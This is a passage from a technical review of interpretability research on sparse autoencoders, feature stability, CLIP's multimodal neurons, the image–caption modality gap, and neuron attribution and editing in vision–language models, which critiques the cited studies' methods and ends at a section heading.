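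Removing a feature is a more direct test. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic feature from the model's activations, its predictions of Arabic text got worse. When they held the feature at its maximum, the model tended to produce Arabic characters. The SAE's training did not use the model's output, so these effects are good evidence that the model uses this direction, but they do not show that it works better than neighbouring ones.

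Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a whole dictionary can replace the original feed-forward blocks. They compared transcoders with a model that used only the most active units in each layer, followed by a learned linear correction. The units reconstructed the block's output less accurately but gave predictions closer to the original model's, so some of what a transcoder reconstructs seems to matter little for predictions. The comparison somewhat favours units, because the correction was trained partly on predictions, unlike ordinary transcoders. The researchers also compared how the blocks and the transcoders respond to small changes in the input. Most of the agreement came from neuron features.

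In an ordinary model, nobody knows the correct directions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem with a model built so that each feed-forward block outputs a sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder's directions were on average 52.6% more similar to these vectors than those of an SAE trained on the output alone. Both were trained on the same output, so a dictionary can describe activations reasonably well and still miss the vectors that the network combines.

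Another response is to search for relevant directions from the start. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, divide a layer's space into perpendicular subspaces, each with one or more dimensions. They score subspace k as

R<sub>k</sub> = (U<sub>k</sub><sup>T</sup>a) · (U<sub>k</sub><sup>T</sup>c)

where a is the layer's activations, c describes how the output responds to them, and U<sub>k</sub><sup>T</sup> picks out the part that lies in the subspace. If the output doesn't respond to anything in a subspace, its score is zero, however strong the activations are. For the class "basketball" in VGG16, this method separated evidence from the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. The search maximises a measure of relevance, however, so a high score on that measure is no longer independent evidence,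 and only an intervention could provide it.

### Larger dictionaries, narrower features

The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary, which is the number of features it can learn. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three. One responded more to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encoded ordinary text. In a still larger dictionary, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts.

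Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suggest that there is an ideal set of very specific features and that a small dictionary summarises groups of similar ones, so both dictionaries would be correct at different levels of detail. But the penalty can also cause splitting that doesn't reflect the layer's own code. In Thorpe's semi-local code, a red triangle switches on one unit for red and one for triangles. A dictionary with eight directions, one per unit, describes every object perfectly at a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with 16 directions, one per object, is just as accurate, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. A large enough SAE would therefore tend to learn a feature for red triangles, although the layer represents colour and shape separately.

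Some concepts need several features. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out when this happens for SAEs with a ReLU. Each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a layer represents temperature along a line, with cold, warm and hot in that order. One feature can separate hot from the rest, but no single feature can separate warm. A feature for "at least warm" and another for "at most warm" can do so if both must be active. Requiring several features to be active together can never pick out "cold or hot", because any feature active for both cold and hot is also active for warm. In general, a set of jointly active features can isolate a concept only if no other examples lie between the concept's own.

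Zhang and colleagues apply their approach to DINOv3, a Transformer trained on images without text. They train SAEs on its 768-number summaries of photographs from ten classes, and measure how well each class matches the images that activate several features together. Because these summaries come from the end of the residual stream, the experiment cannot show whether feed-forward units would match the classes better or worse than combinations of SAE features. Repeating Colin and colleagues' experiment on such a model would also require changes, because NMF does not work with negative activations.

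### A different seed gives a different dictionary

The features an SAE learns depend on the random weights it starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared across random seeds. They recommend treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

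Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2's residual stream to measure how often individual features recur. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the feature's own was at least 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in 5% or fewer. Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity. Many of the unstable features responded to fragments of words or punctuation.

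In late feed-forward layers, the features most likely to recur are the ones that match units. The following percentages come from Shabalin and Piotrowski's counts for transcoders of different sizes, all trained on one layer of a Gemma model:

| Features in the dictionary | Neuron features that recur with another seed | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% |
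| 1 million | 91% | 1% |

In the largest dictionary, about half of the 22,000 features that recurred across seeds did not match a unit, so Shabalin and Piotrowski's claim that only neuron features recur is too strong. But features that don't match a unit recur so rarely that finding one in a single run is weak evidence that the network encodes a concept in that particular group of units.

An unstable feature can still be meaningful. Suppose a layer represents the orientation of an edge as a point in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both can reconstruct every point. Each direction in one SAE is 60° from the nearest direction in the other, a cosine of 0.5, so none of the six would count as recurring, although both SAEs found the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2,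 where the unstable features of one SAE lay in nearly the same subspace as those of another, even though the individual features differed. In such cases, the concept corresponds to the subspace, and the question of which single direction or group of units encodes it has no unique answer.

There are several ways to make dictionaries more stable. In the GPT-2 tests, an SAE with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately than a TopK SAE with similar sparsity. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues also collected features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, it was more stable and reconstructed the activations almost as well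 as a standard SAE. For large vision models, Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed archetypal SAEs, which tie each direction to examples in the data.

Stability alone does not show that a dictionary is good, because the unit axes are the same for every SAE seed, no matter how polysemantic the units are. A stable direction would be better evidence for a group code if its examples were also coherent across its whole range of activation, and if removing it affected the concept more than removing the best single unit did.

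## Image–text encoders such as CLIP

CLIP combines two networks, one for images and one for texts, that produce vectors in the same space, so their vectors show how well a caption fits a photograph. When researchers say that such a model has a unit or a direction for a concept, they may mean any of three things:

- **Selective unit:** one unit responds to few inputs, or only to inputs that share a concept.
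- **Shared direction:** the same direction stands for the concept in image vectors and in text vectors.
- **Joint code:** several units together signal the concept better than any one of them does, and the network uses them together.

### Training on matching pairs

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes CLIP's training goal as a high cosine similarity between the vectors of matching images and captions. For each batch of image–caption pairs, training computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption, multiplies it by a scale factor, and converts each image's scores into probabilities over the captions. The contrastive loss is low when the matching caption gets a high probability for each image and the matching image gets a high probability for each caption.

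Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with each of 99 others. The right caption then has a probability of 36% with a scale factor of 20 and 99.6% with a factor of 50. For a given scale factor, the probability depends on the margin between the right and wrong captions' similarities, so matching vectors can remain far apart. To classify a photograph, users encode phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choose the phrase whose vector is closest to the photograph's.

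CLIP's text encoder is a Transformer, while its image encoder is a convolutional network in some versions and a vision Transformer in others. The image encoder receives only pixels and the text encoder only words, so no unit inside the image encoder can respond to a caption. The coordinates of the shared output space can respond to both images and captions, but there is little reason for concepts to line up with individual coordinates, because rotating both encoders' outputs in the same way would leave every cosine similarity between them unchanged.

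### Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and letters

Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes a 2005 study of neurons in the human medial temporal lobe. One neuron responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, but not to other actors.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) reports similar units in CLIP. Unit 244 in the penultimate layer of one version, which OpenAI announced as the "Spider-Man" neuron, responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to images of the word "spider". Another unit, for the television series *Friends*, responds to Jennifer Aniston. For comparison, the paper shows a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but not noticeably to drawings of them.

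These examples show that one unit can respond to a subject in very different kinds of images, but not how many pictures of Spider-Man fail to activate unit 244, which matters in deciding whether to call it a detector. The Monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet also looked like an excellent detector when judged by its strongest activations.

The version of CLIP with unit 244 has a convolutional image encoder, an enlarged ResNet-50, so the result doesn't show what happens in Transformers. The unit is "multimodal" in that it recognises written words, but it received the word "spider" only as pixels and doesn't process captions.

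Writing the name of another class on an image often makes CLIP choose that class, a "typographic attack" described in *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2023). Units like 244 could explain this, but the attacks alone don't show that any particular unit is responsible.

### What a Transformer unit adds to the output

Gandelsman and colleagues studied the hidden feed-forward units of CLIP's vision Transformers, mainly the 12-layer ViT-B/32. This encoder adds a class token to the image-patch tokens. After the last layer, a matrix P projects the class token into the shared space, so a unit's activity on a patch can affect the output only if later layers carry it to the class token.

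Researchers can measure a unit's effect in several ways. The direct effect is what the unit adds directly to the class token, and for CLIP's feed-forward layers this is almost the same for every image. The indirect effect is the change in the output when an experimenter replaces the unit's activations with their means and lets all later layers respond, but those layers may compensate for the change. Gandelsman and colleagues instead calculated the second-order effect, which is the unit's contribution through later attention heads alone.

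Suppose a unit has activation p<sub>i</sub> on token i. It adds p<sub>i</sub>w to that token, where w is the unit's list of outgoing weights. A later attention head h multiplies the token's contents by a fixed matrix W<sub>h</sub> and adds them to the class token with weight a<sub>i,h</sub>. Leaving out the normalisation steps, the unit's total contribution for image I is:

φ(I) = the sum, over all later heads h, of (the sum over tokens i of a<sub>i,h</sub> × p<sub>i</sub>) × PW<sub>h</sub>w

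The part in brackets is a single number that depends on the image, while PW<sub>h</sub>w is a fixed vector for each head. If a unit has activation 2 on a patch with attention weight 0.3 and activation 1 on a patch with weight 0.1, the head adds 0.7 times its fixed vector.

To see how much these effects matter, the researchers replaced the effects of all units in a layer at once with their averages, then measured accuracy on ImageNet. Layers 8 to 10 mattered most. Replacing the effects in layer 9 reduced accuracy to 29.6%. When they removed the indirect effects instead, accuracy was 52.3%, which suggests that later layers compensated for much of the loss.

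Each unit had a significant effect on less than 2% of images. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers kept each unit's effect only on the 100 images where it was largest, but fell sharply when they replaced the effect on just those images with its average.

This is good evidence that Transformer units in CLIP are selective, but it doesn't mean that each stands for one concept. A unit that affects 2% of ImageNet's validation images could affect every image in 20 classes. The layer has 3,072 units, so if each affects 2% of images, about 60 units affect the average image.

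Accuracy barely fell when the researchers replaced each of a unit's effects on the output with a multiple of that unit's main direction plus a constant. This wasn't guaranteed, because each attention head contributes its own vector and a unit could therefore push the output in many directions. In layer 9, the main direction explained only 48.2% of the variance in the effects.

Because these directions lie in the shared space, the researchers could approximate them with sums of text vectors. They chose the texts from common English words or from about 28,000 generated image descriptions. With 128 texts per unit, accuracy approached its original level. The main words for unit 2914 were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images it affected most included both cars and boats.

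The mixture of cars and boats in the images is better evidence than the number 128 that the unit is polysemantic. That number is not a count of concepts, because describing even a random direction in this model's 512-dimensional shared space would take many texts and produce a list of unrelated words.

The researchers also tested whether such mixtures affect CLIP's decisions. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they took the 100 units that most influenced CLIP's choice between the two, collected other words linked to those units, and used an image generator to create scenes from those words. For this pair, an average of 22.7 out of 100 images fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random units and 3.3 when they were chosen for their similarity to the difference between the two classes. For four other pairs, only 5.3 to 8.0 out of 100 images fooled CLIP, so the mixtures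 have a real but usually small effect.

### A score for single meanings

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, compared raw coordinates with SAE features in a larger vision Transformer, CLIP ViT-L/14. Their MonoSemanticity score measures whether the images that activate a coordinate or feature resemble each other. For every pair of images n and m, a separate image encoder provides a cosine similarity s<sub>nm</sub>. The researchers rescale the activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Writing a<sub>n</sub> for the rescaled activation on image n, the score is:

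MS = (sum of a<sub>n</sub> × a<sub>m</sub> × s<sub>nm</sub>) / (sum of a<sub>n</sub> × a<sub>m</sub>), over all pairs of different images

The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead. That would give any rarely active feature a score near zero, so the reported scores must come from a weighted average like this one.

The table shows results for the image encoder's output. The SAEs are "Matryoshka" SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries so that the first features alone can give a rough reconstruction. The evaluation used two encoders, DINOv2 (a vision Transformer trained without text) and a smaller CLIP model.

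| What the researchers scored | DINOv2 as judge (average / best) | Smaller CLIP as judge (average / best) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.48 / 0.50 |
| SAE with as many features as coordinates | 0.16 / 0.82 | 0.59 / 0.85 |
| SAE with 4 times as many | 0.23 / 0.89 | 0.62 / 0.89 |
| SAE with 64 times as many | 0.13 / 1.00 | 0.54 / 1.00 |

Even without extra width, the average learned feature scores much higher than the average raw coordinate, but the score is a poor measure for raw coordinates. Their values can be negative and are rarely zero, so after rescaling, an ordinary image still has a substantial weight. If a coordinate's activations on 50,000 images are normally distributed, an average image has a weight of about 0.5 and an image in the top 1% about 0.8. Pairs of images from the top 1% then make up only about 0.03% of the total weight. Even if those 500 images all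 showed parrots and had an average similarity of 0.8, they would raise the score only from 0.0135 to 0.0137.

This explains why raw coordinates had an average score of 0.0135 in all five layers tested, with almost no variation. That number is essentially the average similarity of any two ImageNet photographs. An SAE feature is zero on most images, so its score depends only on the images that activate it. Comparing the same number of top images for each coordinate and each feature would be fairer.

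The best scores are also less impressive than they look, because a feature that responds to only two nearly identical photographs would score almost 1.00. In the largest dictionary, an average feature is active on only about 23 of 50,000 images, so some are probably active on just two or three. The SAE with as many features as coordinates also lost information, reproducing only 66.8% of the variance in CLIP's output.

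Pach and colleagues checked the score against the judgements of 71 people, using 1,000 pairs of coordinates or features. For each pair, three people saw the 16 images that most activated each member and chose the set whose images looked more alike and focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was about 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and over 90% when they differed most. These rates combine raw coordinates and learned features, so they don't measure how often people found the raw coordinates' images coherent.

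The raw coordinates in this study come from the residual stream or the shared output, not from the feed-forward units that Gandelsman and colleagues found to be selective. Arora and colleagues raised the same objection to comparisons in language models. For CLIP, the score shows that the images an SAE feature responds to are more similar to each other than an average pair of images, but it doesn't show that SAE features are more coherent than feed-forward units.

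### Using CLIP to judge CLIP

If researchers judge a model's units using the model's own output vectors, as they would if they applied FALCON to CLIP, part of the result is guaranteed. The cosine of two vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their coordinates along perpendicular axes. If the selected images all have a component of 0.5 along some direction, that direction adds 0.25 to the similarity of every pair, whatever the images show. A component of 0.15 adds only about 0.02. Learned directions have an advantage here because they are trained to account for as much of the vectors as possible.

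A different CLIP model avoids this arithmetic but may make the same mistakes. For example, if a unit responds to both spiders and an apple labeled "spider", another CLIP model might rate these images as similar because it also responds to the written word.

DINOv2, the main model Pach and colleagues used for scoring, is a useful check because it was trained without captions. Both scoring models gave learned features higher scores than raw coordinates and matched human judgements about equally often, so circularity alone doesn't explain the result. However, DINOv2 may underrate units like 244 because it may give low similarity scores to a photograph of a spider, a comic-book drawing and a printed word, although people would recognise the common subject. For such units, human judgement is a better test than either model.

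In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use CLIP-like models to label units in both convolutional networks and vision Transformers. They take the images that activate a unit most, crop them to the relevant region, average the vectors of the cropped images, and choose the label whose text vector is closest to this average. Their usual cropping method isn't available for vision Transformers, so they use enlarged activation maps instead, which makes comparisons between the two architectures less direct.

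Averaging can also hide polysemantic units. Suppose that half of a unit's images show rockets and half show morels, that images of the same kind have identical vectors, and that the two kinds' vectors have a cosine of 0.48, roughly the average for ImageNet photographs in the smaller CLIP model above. The average vector then has a cosine of 0.86 with each kind, so a label for either one could fit well. SemanticLens has separate measures for clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy, which are more relevant here than the labels. In either architecture, labelling units one at a time cannot show whether they encode a concept jointly.

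### The gap between images and captions

Images and captions occupy different regions of CLIP's shared space, a separation researchers call the modality gap. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* that two images, or two captions, are closer on average than an image and a caption. Pach and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of only 0.283 between photographs and their correct class names, compared with 0.185 for random class names.

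A simple example shows how such a gap can persist. Suppose every image vector has a component of 0.6 along one axis, every caption vector has a component of −0.6 along the same axis, and the rest of each vector has length 0.8 and represents content. An image and a perfect caption have a cosine of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Two images with unrelated content can have a cosine of 0.36, which makes them closer to each other than an image is to its perfect caption. Because the gap lowers an image's similarity to every caption by the same amount, it doesn't change the probabilities in CLIP's loss.

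This matters when researchers ask whether a learned feature represents a concept in both modalities. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 features on photographs and captions encoded by CLIP and three other image–text models, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For each feature, they calculated:

modality score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on captions)

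A score of 1 means the feature responds only to images, and 0 means it responds only to captions. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1. The pattern was stronger when the researchers gave more weight to features with higher average activation.

Images and captions can share a concept even when a feature for it responds to only one of them, because a feature is more than a direction. It also has a threshold or competes with other features to be active. Suppose photographs of dogs have a component of 0.30 along a dog direction, captions about dogs have 0.20, and other inputs have almost none. With a threshold of 0.25, the feature responds only to the photographs, although the direction carries information about dogs in both modalities.

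Papadimitriou and colleagues found signs of this effect. When they used each direction to tell images from captions, many directions performed almost at chance, particularly in CLIP and AIMv2. Those directions therefore carry little information about modality, but they may not have the same meaning in images and captions, since a direction that means nothing for captions could also perform at chance.

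They therefore also looked for pairs of features that link images and text. To calculate a pair's "bridge score", they multiplied one feature's activation on an image by the other's activation on its caption, averaged these products, and multiplied the average by the cosine of the features' directions. For example, a feature for photographs of surfboards had high scores with several caption features for related descriptions. The score doesn't subtract the joint activity expected by chance, so it tends to be higher for features that are often active.

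In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) removed the average difference between the modalities before training by subtracting the average image vector from images and the average text vector from texts. One feature then responded most strongly to photographs of smiles and to captions about smiling, even though the SAE had learned only from images. This feature is a good example of a shared direction. The result also suggests that the one-sided features in the other study depend partly on how researchers prepare the vectors, though the two studies also used different SAEs.

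Zaigrajew and colleagues named features by comparing each feature's direction with CLIP's vectors for common words. This comparison can show whether CLIP places a word near a direction learned from images, but using it to show that people would recognise the concept would be circular. Of 6,144 features, 140 passed all the checks, which included having a cosine similarity above 0.42 with the best-matching word and at least twice as high as with the next-best word.

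The count depends on whether the researchers subtract a constant vector that the SAE learns during training. When they subtracted it, the highest cosines were about 0.2, so no feature would have reached 0.42. They left it in for the count, which changed the best-matching feature for fewer than 5% of words. The other 6,004 features may still be shared, because many concepts have no single-word name.

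The same SAE also reproduced about 94% of the variance in captions. This is weaker evidence of concepts common to both modalities than it seems, because a typical caption activated more than 1,000 features and the vectors have only 768 coordinates. With that many active features, an SAE could reconstruct captions without having found such concepts.

Oldfield and colleagues tested this more directly. Using only CLIP's vectors for words, they looked for subspaces in which one part of speech, such as nouns, varies a lot and the others vary little. Although these subspaces were learned from text alone, they helped CLIP ViT-B/32 classify photographs more accurately on 14 of 15 datasets. The subspaces have many dimensions, however, so the result doesn't show that each concept has one shared direction.

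Common features such as "red" are also more reproducible than rare ones such as "yaks", so the evidence for shared directions is strongest for common concepts. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on SigLIP2 with different random seeds and found an average similarity of only 0.16 between matched features. The similarity was 0.92 for the 512 features with the highest average activation, which accounted for about 99% of all activation.

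### Do the units work together?

A direction in the output space can receive contributions from a single feed-forward unit or from hundreds, so a shared direction does not establish that units encode a concept jointly. Kwon and colleagues removed feed-forward circuits from CLIP's image encoder and showed that small sets of units matter together, but their experiment did not distinguish joint coding from the sum of the units' individual effects.

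Gandelsman and colleagues used groups of units to locate objects in photographs. For each class name, they chose the 200 units in layers 8 to 10 whose directions matched it best and averaged their activation maps. The averaged maps correctly classified 78.1% of pixels as object or background, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier method they tested. The groups are clearly useful, but the comparison doesn't include single units or smaller groups, so it doesn't show how many units are necessary.

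The units' second-order effects suggest how a joint code could work. For example, one unit might push the output towards boats and cars, another towards boats and bridges, and a third towards boats and birds. If all three are equally active, boats receive three times as much support as cars, bridges or birds, although no unit stands for boats alone. This would be another example of Thorpe's semi-distributed code.

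Another experiment provides some evidence against this. For several photographs, the researchers collected the words linked to all strongly active units in layer 9 (29 to 59 units per image) and added up each word's weights. The words with the highest totals fitted the images well. But the top word for each photograph came from only one or two units, whereas the boat example would suggest that many units contribute the same word.

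The method may underestimate agreement between units, because it describes each unit with a short list chosen from thousands of words. If one unit's list contained "yacht", another's "boat" and a third's "sailing", the method would count them as unrelated. To test whether the units support a common concept, researchers could group words with similar meanings before counting, then remove the units whose words fall in the same group, both one at a time and all together.

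## Multimodal models that generate text

CLIP can rank captions for a photograph but can't write them. Models such as LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL can describe a photograph and answer questions about it, because they pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. The language model's feed-forward units process both pictures and words, so researchers can check whether the same unit responds to a dog in a photograph and to the word "dog" in a sentence.

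### From image patches to words

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, describe the usual design as an image encoder, a projection and a language model in sequence. In LLaVA-1.5, CLIP's vision Transformer divides a picture into a grid of 24 × 24 patches and outputs a vector for each. The projection, a small two-layer network, converts these vectors into 576 image tokens for the language model. The language model processes them together with the tokens of the question and generates its answer one token at a time. The more elaborate InternVL-3.5 merges each block of 2 × 2 patches into one token and encodes the picture twice, once as a whole and once as a set of enlarged tiles.

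Such a model could encode a concept in several places:

- **Encoder units:** the feed-forward units of the image encoder, which receive only pixels.
- **Image-token states:** the language model's residual stream at the positions of the image tokens.
- **Language-model units:** its feed-forward units, which apply the same weights to image tokens and word tokens.
- **Text-token states:** the residual stream at the positions of words, especially the last token before the answer, where the model has combined the picture with the question.

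Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the image tokens that overlapped an object with an average token. In the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, this replaced about 46 tokens (8% of the image tokens) and lowered the share of objects that the model named correctly from 58.1% to 19.4%. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it only to 56.6%. Much of the necessary information is therefore at the object's own positions. This doesn't show that the code is distributed over units, because all of these tokens could carry the concept in the same unit.

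In InternVL-3.5, removing the object's tokens from the enlarged tiles lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, and removing them from the view of the whole picture lowered it by 9.5. Removing both lowered it by 50.1 points, about three times the sum of the separate drops. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this synergy rather than redundancy, but one would expect it if each view can largely replace the other. Accuracy could also fall abruptly if the effects add up, as in the bee example, so the model's confidence in the right answer would be a better measure.

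### Units that turn pictures into words

An early study of language-model units, *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023), examined GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. GPT-J was connected to an image encoder trained without text, and only the linear projection between them was trained on captioned images. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 feed-forward units each, or about 459,000 in total.

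They scored each unit by its contribution to the first noun in the model's caption:

g = z × ∂y/∂z

Here z is the unit's value at an image token before the nonlinear function is applied. y is the noun's logit, which the model converts into a probability. The score is a rough estimate of how much y would fall without the unit. Unlike integrated gradients, it uses the gradient at a single point, so it can miss a unit whose effect has levelled off.

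For each image, Schwettmann and colleagues selected the 100 units with the highest scores and used their outgoing weights to find the ten words each unit promoted most. For about half of the units, most of these were ordinary English words. Unit 2019 in layer 14, for example, promotes "horses", "racing" and "ponies", and responds to horses in photographs. On average, the selected units' masks matched objects in 12 categories better than the masks of random units from the same layers did.

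Removing up to 6,400 of the highest-scoring units lowered the noun's probability by 80% on average, while removing the same number of random units had little effect. This shows that the score finds units that matter, but 6,400 is 64 times the number selected for each image. A drop in probability from 0.5 to 0.1, for example, lowers the log-odds by about 2.2, or an average of 0.0003 per unit. A few units might account for most of that drop, or thousands might each contribute a little, and the result for the whole set doesn't show which. As in the NeurFlow study, the random units may also have been much less active than the chosen ones.

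Schwettmann and colleagues also looked up the words whose vectors were closest to the image tokens entering GPT-J. These words described the images no better than the words closest to random vectors did. The researchers concluded that the translation into language happens inside the Transformer, although the tokens must already contain the information about the image in some form.

### Choosing units by the word they promote

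Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, proposed a score that requires no gradients and applied it to LLaVA and InstructBLIP. For unit i and word t, it is:

s = o<sub>i</sub> × (w<sub>i</sub> · u<sub>t</sub>)

Here o<sub>i</sub> is the unit's activation at the last token before the model writes the word, w<sub>i</sub> is its list of outgoing weights, and u<sub>t</sub> is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of t. If a unit's activation is 4 and its outgoing weights have a dot product of 0.5 with the vector for "church", its score is 2. The score includes only what the unit adds directly to the output, not its effects through later layers.

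When LLaVA described a picture of a church, the highest-scoring unit promoted "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". The second promoted "religious" and "Catholic", and the third "Church", "Luther" and "Bishop". These units seem to form a group with overlapping meanings, some broader than others, but any method that multiplies by w<sub>i</sub> · u<sub>t</sub> will favour units that promote the chosen word. Pan and colleagues compared their top ten units for each noun with those chosen by Schwettmann and colleagues' method, and found that their own units promoted words more similar to the noun. Their selection rule makes that result likely, whatever the units respond to in images.

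A unit that promotes "church" whenever the model is about to write it would get a high score even if the model were completing a sentence without a picture, so Pan and colleagues needed other evidence that the units respond to images. In one example, the units' activations were highest on the image tokens that showed the corresponding object, and the activation map changed little whether they averaged over 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 units. This suggests that the best unit alone can locate the object, but they show this for only a few images.

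They also shuffled the image tokens and found that most of the same units still had the highest scores. This is less surprising given that Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that shuffling all the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 did not reduce the share of objects the model named correctly. If the model still writes the same noun, the same units will tend to score highest.

To test whether the units affect the output, Pan and colleagues added random noise to the outgoing weights of the top five units for a noun. In their published example, the model originally described a tree with branches and leaves against a blue sky. Disturbing the units for "sky" removed the sky from the caption. Disturbing those for "branches" produced gibberish, which indicates general damage rather than the removal of a concept. Disturbing five random units changed nothing. They give examples but no success rates, and the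 comparison favours the chosen units because the effect of the noise depends on a unit's activation. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for each weight, the noise in a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates has a length of about 32, multiplied by the activation. An active unit therefore adds a large random vector to the stream, while an inactive one adds almost nothing.

### Editing a word or a concept

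Pan and colleagues then changed the outgoing weights so that the model would write a different noun. If v<sub>0</sub> is the output vector for the old noun and v<sub>1</sub> the one for the new noun, their method looks for a change Δw that minimises:

o<sub>i</sub> × (w<sub>i</sub> + Δw) · (v<sub>0</sub> − v<sub>1</sub>) + β‖Δw‖

The last term keeps the change small. For any unit with a positive activation, the best direction for Δw is v<sub>1</sub> − v<sub>0</sub>, regardless of the unit's original weights or what it responds to. In effect, the edit attaches the new word to the unit and subtracts the old one.

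The edits worked in the published examples. After an edit based on one photograph of a bird, LLaVA also called the bird in another photograph a cat, and its description of a river without birds stayed the same. This suggests that the edited units are active for birds in general and mostly inactive for the river. But like Dai and colleagues' edits of facts in BERT, these edits were not compared with edits to other, equally active units.

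Some of the new captions also suggest that the edit changed a word more than a concept. When Pan and colleagues replaced "cat" with "clock" in InstructBLIP, the model described "a white clock sleeping in a tree". It had apparently kept the information that the object was asleep, which makes sense only for an animal. LLaVA's captions sometimes fit the new word better, such as one that described an iPhone as lying on a tree stump. But LLaVA generates each word based on the previous ones, so it could have adapted to the word "iPhone" without any change in how it represented the picture.

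Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only single units and leave joint effects to future work. Others have continued to study which units matter. *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* presents another way to score units and reports that units learn knowledge specific to one modality. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) addresses attribution and steering in vision–language models that perform several tasks.

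### Hundreds of units for each concept

The study that comes closest to extending FALCON and NeurFlow to these models cites both of them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, looked for groups of feed-forward units in LLaVA-NeXT and Janus-Pro, which have about 352,000 and 330,000 such units. They covered 80 kinds of object, including some with names of several tokens, such as "fire hydrant", in four steps:

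1. Generate images of the concept and find the patches that show it.
2. Replace those patches with noise inside the image encoder, and have the model write captions for the original and the altered image.
3. Average each unit's activation over the words of each caption, subtract the average for the altered image from that for the original, and keep the 100 units with the largest difference.
4. Combine the lists from all images of the concept, and give each unit a degree of membership between 0 and 1. The degree depends on how often the unit made the list and how large the difference was.

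The result is a fuzzy set, in which units can belong to a concept to different degrees and to several concepts at once. The groups contain 601 units on average in LLaVA-NeXT and 847 in Janus-Pro, or about 0.2% to 0.3% of all units.

These sizes don't measure how many units a concept requires. Wang and colleagues kept the top 20% of each combined list, so the average combined list in LLaVA-NeXT must have had about 3,000 units. If every image had produced the same 100 units, the combined list would have had only those 100, and the group would have had 20. The lists must therefore have varied a lot between images, and adding more images would probably have made the groups even larger.

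The comparison also mixes differences in the picture with differences in the text. For an original image, LLaVA-NeXT wrote that a dog was swimming in the water, and for the altered version it described water with ripples. A unit that responds to the word "swimming" could therefore enter the dog group. Giving the model the same caption to read in both cases would remove this problem.

The new method has the advantage over Pan and colleagues' that it selects units without using the words they promote. The units it chose still promoted words about as similar to the concept as those promoted by units chosen with the two older scores. For LLaVA-NeXT, the average similarity was 0.560 with the new method, 0.549 with Pan and colleagues' score and 0.533 with Schwettmann and colleagues'. For example, a unit in the group for kites promotes "flight" and "flying". This is some evidence that units that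 are more active when an object is visible also help the model write about it.

Wang and colleagues compared how well the activations of equal-sized groups located objects. In one photograph of a chair, their weighted group reached an IoU of 0.52, while groups chosen by the older scores reached 0.31 and 0.34. They also report that adjusting the activations of a concept's group improved the models' answers to questions about images. Neither result shows whether a single unit from the group, or a group of ten, would have done as well.

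### Groups made from labels

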